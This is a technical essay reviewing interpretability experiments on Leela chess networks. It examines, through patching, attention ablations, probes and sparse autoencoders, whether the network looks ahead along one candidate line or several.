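We can learn little about alternative lines from the comparison with the other 4,095 weights, because those weights include any link that might support a rival move, such as one from c8 to d7 in the made-up queen line. As with patching, weakening the rival move would make the knight move *more* likely, which could offset any drop caused by the other cuts. The total effect on the correct move could therefore be small whether or not the head also links moves in a second line.

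### Puzzles where cutting the link does little

In nearly 90% of puzzles, cutting the link lowers the log odds of the correct move by less than 1.5. Some of these effects are still considerable, since a reduction of 1.0 would lower a move's probability from 50% to 27%. But in many puzzles the network doesn't depend much on this link.

One likely reason is that much of what h4 contributes reaches the output without L12H12. Cruz measured the average effect of patching L12H12 in different types of puzzle, and the highest average was 0.73, compared with 1.88 for patching the 3rd move's target square across the full set. The comparison is rough, because the two figures come from different selections of puzzles and log odds don't simply add up.

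Another head may also copy the information when L12H12 fails to, because the information remains on h4 after layer 12 and a head in layer 13 can still read it. Sandmann and colleagues found such a backup in L13H3 when they studied puzzles whose solution the network finds but does not play. Cutting the link in both heads displaced the correct move more often than cutting it in L12H12 alone. An experiment that cuts only one link can therefore underestimate how much the network relies on look-ahead.

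It is also possible that the network solves some of these puzzles without look-ahead. A weak effect from one link is not enough to determine which explanation applies to a given puzzle.

In 70% of puzzles, the largest weight is not on the link from the 3rd move to the 1st, and Jenner and colleagues don't say where it is instead. It could connect two squares of an alternative line, or two squares that belong to no line. A breakdown by candidate move would be an easy way to look for alternative lines.

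### Heads that follow the moves of a piece

L12H12 can only copy information already stored at h4. Before h4 can hold the information that a rook there would give mate, the network has to relate h4 to other squares, including those the rook would attack. Jenner and colleagues found heads that seem suited to this, which they call piece movement heads. In a rook head, for example, each square attends mostly to the squares a rook could reach from it.

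The researchers identified these heads by inspecting attention patterns in random positions. They counted 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, spread fairly evenly over the 15 layers. These 78 heads make up more than a fifth of all heads in the network. The researchers also saw weaker signs of heads for other pieces but left them out.

The existence of such heads is not evidence of look-ahead. Any network that plays chess well needs to know what the rooks on the board attack now, and Jenner and colleagues expect that these heads do many simpler jobs of this kind. To test whether the heads also help with future moves, they designed an ablation that hides the consequences of the 3rd move:

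- They selected the heads that match the piece making the 3rd move. For a rook move, these are the 29 rook heads.
- In these heads, they zeroed every weight that carries information out of the 3rd move's target square.
- They spared the weight that carries information from that square back to the square where the piece starts, so that the network could still consider the move itself.

In the running example, this would cut every link out of h4 in the rook heads except the one to d4, where the rook stands, for a total of 29 × 63 = 1,827 weights. The example only illustrates the method, though, because the experiment used puzzles whose solutions continue beyond the 3rd move. If the 3rd move gives mate, the resulting position is easy to evaluate.

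The ablation lowered the log odds of the network's top move by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. In two controls, Jenner and colleagues cut the links out of the same square in the heads for other pieces, and out of a random square in the matching heads. Both effects were small. The large effect therefore depends on combining the right piece with the right square, not just on zeroing many weights or isolating an important square in any set of heads. We would expect this if the network were working out what a rook on h4 would do.

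This doesn't mean the piece movement heads matter six times as much as L12H12. The ablation removes more than a thousand weights across many layers, while the L12H12 experiment removes one, and the two experiments use different puzzles.

The two experiments also overlap. Cutting all links out of the 3rd move's target square also cuts any link from it directly to the 1st move's target square. If a rook could travel between these squares, a rook head might carry information between them, as L12H12 does. Some of the effect could then come from blocking the return of information to the 1st move. The controls don't rule this out, because heads for other pieces would put little weight on that link, and a random square would have little information to send.

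The known path between the two kinds of head is also incomplete. A rook head can carry information to the black king's square that a rook on h4 would attack it. But whether this is mate depends on where else the king can go and whether Black can block the check or capture the rook. Some part of the network has to combine these facts, and the result has to reach g6. Jenner and colleagues did not trace these steps and say the heads they found are far from a full explanation of the look-ahead.

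A piece movement head works on all squares at once. While a rook head relates h4 to the squares a rook would attack from there, it can do the same for c8, so exploring the queen line as an alternative would not require a second pass or a separate set of heads. The control with a random square is not evidence against the network exploring both lines, since a random square will rarely be on a rival line, and cutting the links of a rival line would tend to help the correct move.

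### Different heads for different puzzles

L12H12 stands out in the average over all puzzles, but its role varies a lot with the type of puzzle. Cruz patched the heads separately for each pattern of target squares.

| Puzzle group | Heads with a clear effect when patched |
|---|---|
| 112 | L12H12 |
| 111 | L11H10 and L11H13 |
| 122, 123 | no single head |
| 11223, 11233 | L12H12, and L13H3 to a lesser extent |
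| 11234 | L12H12 and L12H17 |
| 11222, 12223 | L12H17, with hardly any effect from L12H12 |
| 12233, 12234 | no single head |

In the 111 group, all three moves land on the same square, so no head has to move information about the 3rd move to the 1st move's square. It is less clear what L11H10 and L11H13 do. Patching their whole output has an effect in this group, but little changed when Cruz cut their links between the squares of the solution in longer puzzles of a similar type.

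The groups without a clear head are harder to interpret. In 123 puzzles, patching the 3rd move's target square has a moderate effect, so the network does use something stored there. Several heads may carry similar information, so that if one is patched, the others still supply it. In another 122 puzzles, patching the square has little effect, so there may be less information for any head to carry. In either case, the lack of a prominent head doesn't show that the network makes no use of the future move.

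Cruz also split the 112 puzzles by whether the solution ends in mate. Cutting L12H12's link from the 3rd move to the 1st had a much clearer effect in the mating puzzles, and he found the same tendency in five-move puzzles. The head may therefore be partly specialised for mating attacks, though mating puzzles could also differ from the others in ways he did not control for.

L12H17, by contrast, is more active when the line does not end in mate. It has no major role in three-move puzzles. In longer ones, it seems to carry information from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st's, especially when the player's 5th move lands on the same square as the 1st. In that case (11231 in Cruz's labels), the network relies on L12H17 more than on L12H12. L13H3 carries information in the same direction but has a smaller role. Cruz saw it mainly in puzzles of the types 11223 and 11233.

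In longer puzzles, Cruz found that L12H12 also carries information from the 5th move's target square to the 1st's, in the 11223 and 11234 cases. In some seven-move puzzles, it also carries information weakly from the 7th move's target square. Its activity roughly follows the rule he proposed for patching squares, with the strongest effect when the opponent has just captured the piece that moved. But in 12334 puzzles, the rule predicts that information will come mainly from the 5th move, and it comes from the 3rd instead. Cruz writes that in 12344 puzzles the head "seems to be doing something else entirely".

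This specialization among heads makes a second line harder to find. If the knight sacrifice leads to mate and the queen line only wins a pawn, the sacrifice might rely on L12H12 and the queen line on L12H17 or several weaker heads. An experimenter who examined only L12H12 would find one line, even if the network looked ahead along both.

### Room for two lines in one head

A single head could also serve both lines, because each receiving square has its own row of attention weights. In L12H12, for example, the row for g6 could give a weight of 0.6 to h4 while the row for d7 gives 0.5 to c8 in the same pass. The weights have to sum to one only within each row, so a large weight in one row doesn't limit the weights in another. The knight's target square, g6, would then receive information about the rook on h4, and the queen's target square, d7, about the rook on c8.

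The information would also arrive where the policy head can use it, since g6 and d7 are the target squares of the two first moves. The network does not need to select a first move before layer 12, because each square's query comes from that square's own activations, so g6 and d7 can both have queries that match the keys of their own follow-ups.

This argument shows only what the design permits. The network might have learned to form a useful query only on the target square of the move it already favours. The solved puzzles don't show whether it did, because when the link from h4 to g6 has the largest weight in the head, the link from c8 to d7 could have the second largest or a weight near zero. Cruz's puzzles with two good first moves are a more direct test.

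The arrangement works less well when two first moves have the same target square. Suppose White's alternative to the knight sacrifice is to put a bishop on g6 and follow up with a move to e8. Both lines now depend on the row for g6, where the weights for h4 and e8 together cannot exceed one. With weights of 0.4 and 0.3, the head would copy

0.4 · value(h4) + 0.3 · value(e8) + (the contributions of the other squares)

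to g6. Nothing in this sum marks h4 as belonging to the knight and e8 as belonging to the bishop. The policy head also uses the same target vector for both moves, so a promising rook move to h4 could raise the score of the bishop move by mistake.

The network could still distinguish the two lines if it learned to label them. Suppose the source vectors for the knight's and bishop's squares are perpendicular unit vectors, u and v. If the target vector for g6 is a·u + b·v, the knight move scores a and the bishop move scores b. The network could then store the outcome of the knight line in a and the outcome of the bishop line in b. It could also use different heads for the two lines. So the network could follow both lines despite the shared target square, but it would need to do more than copy each continuation to its own square.

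One row can at least draw on two continuations of the *same* first move. Cruz found ten puzzles in which the first two moves are fixed and the player can then give mate in two ways. In the puzzle with the strongest effect, both mating squares supported the choice of the first move, although L12H12 contributed relatively little. No labels are needed here, because both continuations favour the same move.

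A similar conflict can arise at the other end of the link when two first moves have different target squares but share a follow-up, such as the rook move to h4. If the rook gives mate there after the knight sacrifice but only a harmless check after the queen move, the network needs different information on g6 and d7. L12H12 computes only one value for h4, so both squares would receive the same 32 numbers from it, scaled by their attention weights. The network would have to combine those numbers with what it already stores on g6 and d7 to reach different results, and only two layers of attention follow layer 12.

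## Reading future moves with probes

Patching and cutting attention links show that the network's choice depends on something stored at h4, but not what is stored there. To narrow this down, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to find the 3rd move from the network's activations. They modelled the probe on L12H12, the head that often links the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's.

### The bilinear probe

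The probe starts from the target square of the 1st move, t₁. In a solved puzzle, this is where the network's top move lands. The probe then gives every square y on the board a probability of being the 3rd move's target square, t₃:

Pr(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax over y of [ (U h_y) · (V h_t₁) + c ]

Here h_y is the list of 768 activations of square y after a given layer, and h_t₁ is the same list for the first move's target square. U and V are learned matrices that each reduce 768 numbers to 32. The dot product of the two shorter lists measures how well the squares match, and the softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. The learned constant c adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't change the probabilities. The probe is called bilinear because the score is linear in each square's activations when the other square's activations are fixed.

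In the running example, t₁ is g6, and the probe succeeds if h4 matches g6 better than any other square does. L12H12 computes its attention weights in much the same way, from queries and keys, but adds the Smolgen term. Jenner and colleagues report that the head's query-key part alone is enough to read off the 3rd move's target square.

A second probe of the same form, with its own matrices, takes t₃ and predicts the square where the 3rd move starts. It is trained with the true t₃ but tested with the first probe's prediction.

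The researchers trained a separate probe for each layer on 70% of their puzzles, about 15,750, and tested it on the other 6,750 or so. Changing the training settings, or the number 32, made little difference. Accuracy mostly rose from layer to layer and peaked at 92% (±1 percentage point) after layer 12. They give this as the accuracy for the move in their abstract, but for the target square alone in their results section.

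In a 2026 version of their paper, Sandmann and colleagues report 90% for the same kind of probe on their own solved puzzles. They used a slightly different selection of puzzles, so the two-point gap probably means little.

### What a probe can get from the board alone

A random guess among 64 squares would be right 1.6% of the time. Jenner and colleagues' probe reached 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights. Even a random network passes on a scrambled version of the board, and the probe can learn from this where follow-up moves tend to land. The probe's accuracy was 77 points higher on the trained network, and that difference must come from something the network learned in training.

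A random network is a fairly lenient control, though, because it may scramble facts that would help the probe if stated plainly. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a stricter control for an image model that plays chess by drawing its move onto a picture of the board. The paper uses probes to predict the opponent's reply and the player's follow-up from the model's activations on a million puzzles. One baseline replaces the activations with a description of the board that includes the true first move. The activations predict both future moves better than this baseline. The experiment also leaves the squares of earlier moves out of each target, because when the opponent recaptures, a probe could otherwise find the reply just by locating the first move.

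The three studies of Leela's look-ahead do not report a baseline of this kind. It would probably score above 15%, since knowing the board and the knight move to g6 makes the rook move easier to guess. It is hard to say how much of the 77-point gap would remain. The probe can only match pairs of squares, so it could hardly work out a checkmate by itself. But the trained network may supply facts about the current board that make the answer easy, such as that a rook on h4 would give an unstoppable check.

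### One labelled line per position

The probe has one correct answer per puzzle, taken from the principal variation. The 92% therefore measures how often the network's activations reveal the follow-up to the move it is about to play, but not whether they also reveal other follow-ups.

In the made-up position, White can also play the queen to d7 and then the other rook to c8. Suppose that, for the knight move to g6, the probe gives h4 a score of 9, c8 a score of 6 and each of the other 62 squares a score of 2. After the softmax, h4 has a probability of about 90%, c8 has 4.5%, and every other square has less than 0.1%. This would count as a correct answer, and the reported accuracy would be the same if c8 had scored no higher than the other 62 squares.

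A low score for c8 would prove little either. The probe is trained to lower the score of every square except the labelled one. If the activations mark both h4 and c8 as squares where a strong move will land, a good probe learns to tell them apart and give c8 a low score when t₁ is g6. We would therefore expect high accuracy whether the network follows one line or follows two and keeps them separate.

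### Giving the probe a rejected first move

The formula doesn't require t₁ to be the network's own choice. An experimenter could leave the network's activations as they are, put d7 in place of g6, and see whether the probe now picks c8. The three accounts of the network's look-ahead predict different results:

| What the network does | 3rd move readable after the move it plays? | 3rd move readable after a rejected move? |
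|---|---|---|
| Follows only its favoured line | Yes | No better than the baseline |
| Follows several lines | Yes | Yes |
| Follows a risky line, drops it, and picks a safe move by rule of thumb | No better than the baseline | Yes, for the risky line |

None of the three Leela studies reports this test for rejected moves in general. The closest published result comes from Sandmann and colleagues, who used puzzles where the network had dropped the correct first move. When they gave the probe that move, it found the third move's target square in up to 79% of the puzzles.

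This test could mislead, because a probe trained on solved puzzles may make little use of t₁. Each position in its training data has only one first move, so training never requires two answers for the same board. If V h_t₁ is nearly the same list of 32 numbers in every puzzle, the score depends only on y, and the probe just detects the square where the player's next strong move will land. It would then pick h4 for d7 as well, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that the queen line is missing. The experimenter could check for this by replacing t₁ with a random square. If accuracy stayed near 92%, the probe would not be using the first move.

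The probe could also make the opposite mistake if c8 stands out only as a weak point in Black's position. To rule this out, c8 should score clearly higher when t₁ is d7 than when t₁ is g6, and h4 should score clearly higher when t₁ is g6. A probe that passed both checks on the same activations would be good evidence that the network encodes two lines at once.

The second line also needs a label. An experimenter could play the queen move, run the network on the new position to get Black's reply, and run it again to get White's follow-up. For many rejected moves this label would not be useful, because Black has several reasonable replies and White's follow-up depends on which one Black chooses. A probe would then do badly even if the network had examined every reply. The 609 puzzles that Cruz assembled avoid this problem, since the network gives at least 70% probability to the reply and to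 the follow-up in both lines. With two first moves each, they would allow 1,218 tests of a probe trained on the larger set. But the network also gives both first moves at least 30% in these puzzles, so a positive result would apply only to close alternatives, and testing clearly rejected moves would require a new set of puzzles.

### Later moves and the opponent's replies

Cruz trained probes on longer solutions. In one group of seven-move puzzles (1123456 in his labels), accuracy falls with each later move he examined, and for the 7th move it is only slightly better than on a random network. This fits the small effect of patching the 7th move's target square. But the probe had far fewer puzzles to learn from, and in some of them the network may expect a different 7th move from the annotated one, so the result is weak evidence that the network's look-ahead stops there.

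His other main example is the 12345 group, in which all five moves land on different squares. This group is useful for testing whether probes can find the opponent's moves, because a probe can't find the 2nd move just by picking the 1st move's target square. The probes found the squares of both players' moves with high accuracy, which was generally highest after layer 13. Patching the squares of the 2nd and 4th moves had little effect in any group.

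Probes read the opponent's 4th move less accurately than the player's 5th, breaking the pattern of falling accuracy. Cruz suggests that the network represents the opponent's moves less directly or with more uncertainty. The selection of puzzles could also explain the result. Lichess ensures that the player has only one winning move at each turn, and the 2024 filter keeps puzzles where the first reply is obvious, but the opponent may have more than one good 4th move. If two defences are equally good and both lose to the same 5th move, a network could predict the 5th move with confidence but not the 4th.

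The same filter may explain why even probes on the random network predicted the 2nd move notably better than later ones. Cruz mentions common patterns in chess openings as another possible reason. A puzzle was included only if a weak network easily found the reply, so a probe can probably guess many replies from the board. We should therefore discount some of the high accuracy for the 2nd move. The 4th and 5th moves are more informative because probes on the random network predict them less accurately.

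### Present and used

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations. To show that the network uses it, an experimenter has to change it and see the output change. The network may not use the information a probe finds, because a probe can pick up any pattern that predicts its label, while each layer of the network responds to only some patterns. The information may also be left over from an earlier step or serve some other purpose.

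The probe can still read the 3rd move's target square after the network has mostly finished using it. The probe is most accurate after layer 12, about where h4 loses most of its influence to g6, so the accuracy curve doesn't show when the network uses the rook move. In the seven-move puzzles, accuracy drops sharply only at the last layer. Cruz attributes this drop to the output heads needing the next move but not the later ones.

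It is less clear whether the network uses what the probes find about the opponent's moves. To judge whether the knight is safe on g6, the network needs to know that a pawn can take it, and a probe can use this fact to predict the 2nd move even if the network never considered the position after the capture. But patching could miss a reply that the network does use, since hiding the opponent's best reply makes the player's move look no worse. So both views are compatible with probes finding the replies and patching having weak effects.

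A successful probe on d7 and c8 would be evidence only that the network encodes the second line. To show that the network also uses this information, someone would have to change it and find that the queen move's probability changes as a result. One way to change it would be to shift the activations along the directions a probe has learned.

### Good and poor continuations in sparse autoencoders

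Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to look for structure in a network's activations without the labels that a probe needs. It rewrites the activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary, and researchers then look at the positions in which each feature is active. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, applied this method to good and poor continuations in an older, convolutional Leela network.

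From each starting position s₀, Poupart sampled a good line and poor ones that avoid the best moves. He then paired the activations for s₀ with those for a position t moves later:

h⁺ = [h(s₀); h(s_t⁺)] for the good line

h⁻ = [h(s₀); h(s_t⁻)] for a poor line

The autoencoder divides its features into a common group c and a differentiating group d, and its training adds the penalty

|c⁺ − c⁻| + |d⁺ ⊙ d⁻|

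summed over all features, where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The first term pushes the common features to be equal for both lines, so that they describe the shared starting position. The second discourages any differentiating feature from being active for both. Poupart picked out some features that seem to correspond to chess ideas, such as a threat by a rook or a safe square for the king.

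The features separate good lines from poor ones only weakly. A linear classifier using all of them had a precision of 0.584 and a recall of 0.571. If both kinds of line were equally common in the test, it was right about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Even a perfect classifier would not show look-ahead in a single pass, because Poupart played each line forward and gave the network the later position as a new input, so h(s_t⁺) describes a board the network has been shown. In the made-up position, this is like putting the rook on c8 and then finding a feature for the rook on c8. The question is whether h(s₀) already contains that information before the rook moves. Training probes on Poupart's lines to predict features of the later positions from h(s₀) alone, once for the good line and once for a poor one, could help answer this.

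## Puzzles with two good lines

In the standard puzzles only one line looks strong, so they can't show whether Leela's policy network also looks ahead along a second one. Cruz therefore searched for positions where the network splits its probability between two first moves and gives a high probability to one continuation after each. He then patched the squares of both lines. His experiment, published in Transactions on Machine Learning Research, is the most direct test so far of look-ahead along a second line.

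### From 4 million puzzles to 609

Cruz started from all 4,062,423 puzzles in the Lichess database and kept those that met these conditions:

- The network gives each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%.
- After either first move, it gives one reply at least 70%, and after that reply it gives one follow-up at least 70%.
- One of the two lines is the puzzle's solution, which has exactly three moves and does not end in mate.
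- The 1st and 3rd moves of the two lines land on four different squares, and no 3rd move lands on the square of an opponent's reply.

He also kept the usual limits on the weak network, Little Demon 2. Only 609 puzzles passed, about one in 6,700.

Cruz left out mates because the network seems to behave differently whenever a mate in two is a likely option, even if it isn't the most likely one. He needed four different squares so that each patch would affect one move of one line. This condition also removes positions where the two lines contain the same two moves in a different order. Such positions are common in chess and would be useless here.

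The network rates the two lines as equally good, but one of the first moves is clearly worse, because Lichess accepts a puzzle only if a single move keeps the advantage. If the network compares the outcomes of the two lines, it doesn't distinguish them well in these positions. The weaker line may also fail only after the three moves that Cruz recorded.

In a variant of the earlier made-up position, both lines win material instead of giving mate. Line A is knight to g6, then rook to h4; line B is queen to d7, then the other rook to c8. The standard corrupted boards only have to spoil line A, so patching with them can miss line B. Cruz therefore required a change that spoils both lines, leaving both first moves legal but much less likely.

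One small change can spoil two lines only if both depend on the same thing, such as an undefended piece that both attack. The activations on c8 may then carry information about the failure of line A as well as line B. This overlap would tend to make the knight move less likely after a patch to c8, so it can't be the reason if the patch makes the move more likely.

### What patching does to each line

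Cruz sorted the puzzles by the pattern of their target squares and plotted four groups, with 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles, or 267 of the 609 in total. The group of 71 is labelled 123425, where the first three digits stand for the target squares in line A and the last three for those in line B. The opponent's reply is the 2 in both lines, so it lands on the same square and may often be the same move.

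Each group has two panels. One shows how patching each square changes the log odds of line A's first move, and the other shows the same for line B's first move. Line A is the line whose first move the network finds more likely, which isn't always the solution. As in the earlier experiments, a negative log odds reduction means that a move became more likely. (A formula in Cruz's appendix uses the opposite sign.)

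Patching the target square of line B's 1st move (d7 in the example) consistently makes line A's 1st move more likely, and Cruz calls the effect strong. Patching g6 likewise makes the queen move more likely. The results for the 3rd moves are similar but less regular. Patching c8 often makes the knight move more likely, and patching h4 often does the same for the queen move. Line B's squares affect line A most in the groups where L12H12, the head that links the 3rd move's target square to the 1st's, responds strongly.

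Cruz shows these effects as curves without listing their values, and describes their range as smaller than in puzzles with one line. The samples are also small. In the 2024 experiment, the effect of patching the 3rd move's target square had a standard deviation of at least 2.2 across puzzles. With the same spread, the standard error of the average effect would be about 0.37 for 36 puzzles and about 0.21 for 111, compared with 0.02 in 2024. The spread here is probably smaller because the effects are smaller, but an average effect of a few tenths in the smallest group could still be due to chance.

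### How much a gain for the other move proves

Because the probabilities of all moves sum to one, a move's probability can rise without any change in its own score. Suppose the network gives the knight move 50%, the queen move 40%, and all other moves 10% together. Lowering the queen move's score by 1.5 multiplies its share by e^(−1.5), or about 0.22, which turns 40 into 8.9. The shares now add up to 68.9, so the knight move's probability rises to 50 / 68.9, or about 73%.

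The table shows this case and two others, with the change in log odds in brackets.

| Change in score | Knight move (A) | Queen move (B) | Other moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 40.0% | 10.0% |
| B falls by 1.5 | 72.5% (+0.97) | 13.0% (−1.50) | 14.5% |
| A falls by 1.5 | 18.2% (−1.50) | 65.4% (+1.04) | 16.4% |
| Both fall by 1.5 | 37.1% (−0.53) | 29.7% (−0.46) | 33.2% |

We learn little when patching d7 makes the knight move more likely. The policy head uses d7 to score the queen move, so patching d7 in a late layer will almost certainly change that score, and the softmax then shifts the lost probability to the other moves. Cruz takes the result as a sign that the network can weigh immediate alternatives, but a network that scored every move without looking ahead would produce the same result.

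The same applies when a patch changes the network's top move. Cruz writes that corrupting the squares of one line often leads the network to pick the other, as we would expect from look-ahead. But when the knight move has 50% and the queen move 40%, their scores differ by only ln(50/40), or 0.22, so almost any damage to the knight move would put the queen move first.

Patching c8 is more informative because the policy head doesn't normally use c8 to score either first move, so the patch has to work through attention. The simplest explanation for the knight move's gain is that the queen move's score fell, which would mean that this score depended on something stored at c8. This supports the third claim about alternative lines, that their future moves affect the output.

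Cruz's conditions leave a loophole because they cover the squares where pieces land but not the squares they start from. In some puzzles, the player's 3rd move lands on the square that the first piece left, and the policy head uses that square to score the first move. This probably doesn't explain the result, because when Cruz earlier separated out such cases among ordinary three-move puzzles, they behaved like the rest.

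The effect of c8 does not show that the network compares outcomes. Cruz would have found the same results if the network raised each first move's score whenever its follow-up was possible, without working out which line ends better.

His two panels could in principle reveal a more direct link between the lines. If a patch lowers only B's score, B's log odds fall by the same amount d. If b is B's original probability and r is the probability of all moves other than A and B, A's log odds should rise by

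ln[ (b + r) / (b · e^(−d) + r) ]

With b = 0.4, r = 0.1 and d = 1.5, this gives 0.97. If A's log odds actually rose by 1.4, A's own score would have to be about 0.43 higher relative to the other moves. That would mean the failure of line B made the network rate line A more highly, in addition to the softmax's effect. Cruz doesn't make this calculation. Finding no extra rise wouldn't rule out that the network compares the lines, but finding one would be hard to explain if the lines never interact.

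The arithmetic also helps explain why Cruz's effects are small. He attributes this largely to the network dividing its probability between two lines. Lowering a move's score by 1.5 lowers its log odds by 1.5 whatever its starting probability, so the division doesn't by itself weaken the effect of a patch on its own line. But the corrupted boards may be milder. If Cruz kept the rule that a first move must fall below 10%, a move that starts at 50% has to lose 2.2 in log odds, while one that starts at 30% has to lose only 1.35. The changes to the board also spoil both lines, and the last row of the table shows that when two moves fall together, each offsets much of the other's loss.

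### Raw scores beside probabilities

Reporting the scores before the softmax is an easier way to separate a move's own gain from other moves' losses. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) do this in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* for one position with another Leela network, BT4. They break the network's computation into many small learned components, called features, and switch them off one at a time.

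Lin and colleagues study a position in which White can checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen. BT4 gives this move a probability of 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1% for a queen capture on d7. When they switch off the feature that registers White's pawn on g2, the probability of the mating move rises to 90.6%.

| Move | Score and probability before | Score and probability after |
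|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, mate | 2.04 (28.8%) | 3.53 (90.6%) |
| Pawn takes g7 | 2.26 (35.8%) | −0.79 (1.20%) |
| Queen takes d7 | 1.95 (26.1%) | −2.24 (0.28%) |

The mating move's own score rises by 1.49, which alone would have raised its probability to only about 64%. Almost all of the remaining gain comes from the fall in the other two captures' scores. The combined score of all the remaining moves changes by only about 0.2, so the scores have not simply all shifted together. In log odds, the mating move gains about 3.2, less than half of which comes from its own score.

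A similar table for Cruz's puzzles would show whether patching c8 lowers the queen move's score, raises the knight move's score, or does both.

### One line in each puzzle, or two

Even a clear average effect for both lines wouldn't show that the network follows both in the same position. Suppose the network follows only line A in half of the puzzles and only line B in the other half. In each puzzle, cutting the link for the line it follows lowers that line's log odds by 1, and cutting the other link has no effect. The average drop for each line would be 0.5, the same as if cutting either link lowered its line's log odds by 0.5 in every puzzle.

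This is a real possibility here, because the first moves are close in probability and a network that followed a single line might pick either. It would help to count the puzzles in which both patching h4 clearly lowers the knight move's log odds and patching c8 clearly lowers the queen move's. Cruz reports averages but not this count. However, line B is by definition the less likely line, so if the network followed only the line it slightly preferred, we would expect line B's 3rd move to have little effect on average. Cruz often found that it did have an effect.

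Both first moves have a probability of at least 30%, so neither line is one the network has rejected. Cruz notes that the two probabilities differ noticeably in about half to two thirds of the puzzles, but even then the split can't be wider than 70% to 30%. The results therefore don't show whether the network looks ahead from a move to which it gives 4%. To find out, an experimenter would have to measure that move's own log odds, because removing the move would barely raise the favourite's probability.

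### Blocking one winning route or both

The value output gives another way to test whether the network looks ahead along two lines, because it rates the position as a whole instead of dividing probability among rival moves.

In the December 2024 podcast episode *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Filan first suggested testing which move the network chooses. White can reach mate through either a knight move or a rook move, and the network prefers the knight move. The test is whether the network switches to the rook move when an experimenter hides the later knight move that gives mate. A switch would be hard to interpret, because if the rook move already has the second-highest probability, it will come first as soon as the knight move's probability falls far enough.

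Jenner's informal, unpublished test used the evaluation, which stayed high when his group blocked one winning move and fell disproportionately when they blocked both. He told Filan that this looked like "some kind of logical 'or' or maximum structure". In symbols, the network would compute something like

V = max(V_A, V_B)

where V_A and V_B are the values of the two lines. If both lines win, spoiling one leaves the maximum unchanged. A network that followed only one line would lose its reason for optimism when that line failed, so the result favours a network that registers both.

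But a large joint effect can also come from simple addition. Suppose the log odds of a win are −1, plus 3 for each route to mate that the network recognises:

| Routes left | Log odds of a win | Chance of a win |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 5 | 99% |
| One | 2 | 88% |
| None | −1 | 27% |

This network only adds up two signs of a winning position and never takes a maximum. Even so, blocking one route lowers the probability by 11 percentage points and blocking both lowers it by 72, far more than twice as much. In log odds the drops are 3 and 6, so the joint effect is exactly the sum of the separate ones. If the network took a maximum, blocking one route would have almost no effect and blocking both would have a large one. Jenner doesn't say in the interview which scale his group used.

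Because the two routes in his puzzles ended so similarly, the network may also have recognised one attack that White could start in two ways. A stronger test would use puzzles whose two lines win for unrelated reasons.

All these experiments damage a line and observe what the network does without it. A more convincing experiment would insert a good continuation for the second move and show that the network switches to that move. Jenner told Filan that his group had no such result. They could remove the direction that a probe uses to read a future move, and this often made the network play worse, but so did other changes to the activations of similar size.

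### Each line's own link in L12H12

Cruz also cut individual links in L12H12 for his puzzles with two lines. Within each line, the head still mainly carries information from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's. In the made-up position, it carries information from h4 to g6 and from c8 to d7. Cruz found no significant effect from cutting links between the lines, such as one from c8 to g6. He adds that the separate links appear when both lines have the pattern AAC, in which the opponent captures the piece that has just moved.

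We would expect this if each first move's target square received information from its own continuation, which an attention head's design allows. It also strengthens the patching result. Patching c8 replaces everything the network stores there, including facts unrelated to the queen move. The link from c8 to d7 is more specific because it connects line B's third move to that line's first move. If c8 mattered only as a general weak point in Black's position, we would have less reason to expect the head to send information from c8 to d7 rather than to g6.

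Comparing the lines wouldn't require links between them, so the lack of links in L12H12 isn't evidence against a comparison. Other heads might still link the lines. The patching results come from groups of 36 to 111 puzzles, and Cruz says his strict conditions limit the sample, so the tests could also have missed a weak link.

Lin and colleagues found a similar separation in BT4 with a different method. For each position, they took the 100 features that most influenced each of the two most likely moves, then divided the number of features the two sets shared by the number in either set.

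| Positions | Mean overlap | Features in common, out of 100 (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | 13 |
| One move clearly ahead | 1.63% | 3 |
| Two moves close together | 8.39% | 15 |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% | 24 |
| Random sets of features | 0.17% | fewer than 1 |

The features for one move also had little influence on those for the other. In positions with a clear favourite, switching off a feature changed later features for the same move by 67.1% on average, and features for the other move by only 1.8%. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network reasons about candidate moves in parallel.

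However, these figures cover only first moves, not the moves that follow. A network that recognised one pattern around g6 and another around d7 would also use different features for the two moves. The policy head makes this more likely because it scores each move from its starting and destination squares, and the overlap is largest when the moves share a starting square. The softmax may also partly explain why close rivals overlap more. Lin and colleagues measure a feature's influence by the change in a move's probability, and when two moves share most of the probability, a feature that changes one move's score changes the probability of both.

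### Positions with two mates

Cruz left mates out of the main set but studied them separately, because L12H12 is especially active when a line ends in mate. He looked for puzzles of the 112 type in which the network's top two moves both force mate in two, and found none among the 4 million on Lichess. He suggests that such positions may be extremely unlikely and may never have appeared in the network's training data. Their absence from Lichess is weak evidence for this, because Lichess rejects puzzles with more than one winning move. In ordinary games, a player with an overwhelming attack also often has several ways to force mate.

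Cruz therefore made some positions by hand. In one of them, White can move to f7 and then give mate on g8, or move to d7 and then give mate on c8. The network chooses neither line. L12H12 still attends mainly to the squares of these two lines, but only weakly. When Cruz altered the position to discourage rook moves, the network preferred the mating lines, and the head attended to their squares much more strongly.

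In this position the head connects g8 with f7 and c8 with d7, as expected. Unlike in the main set, it also connects the third move of each line with the first move of the other. Cruz suggests that these cross-links may reflect a sophisticated evaluation of several winning lines.

A simpler explanation is that the head doesn't distinguish the lines here. If the keys of g8 and c8 both mark a square where White can give mate, and the queries of f7 and d7 both select for such a square, all four pairs will match. Similar queries and keys are likely because the two lines closely resemble each other. Mixing up the lines would do no harm, because both lead to mate.

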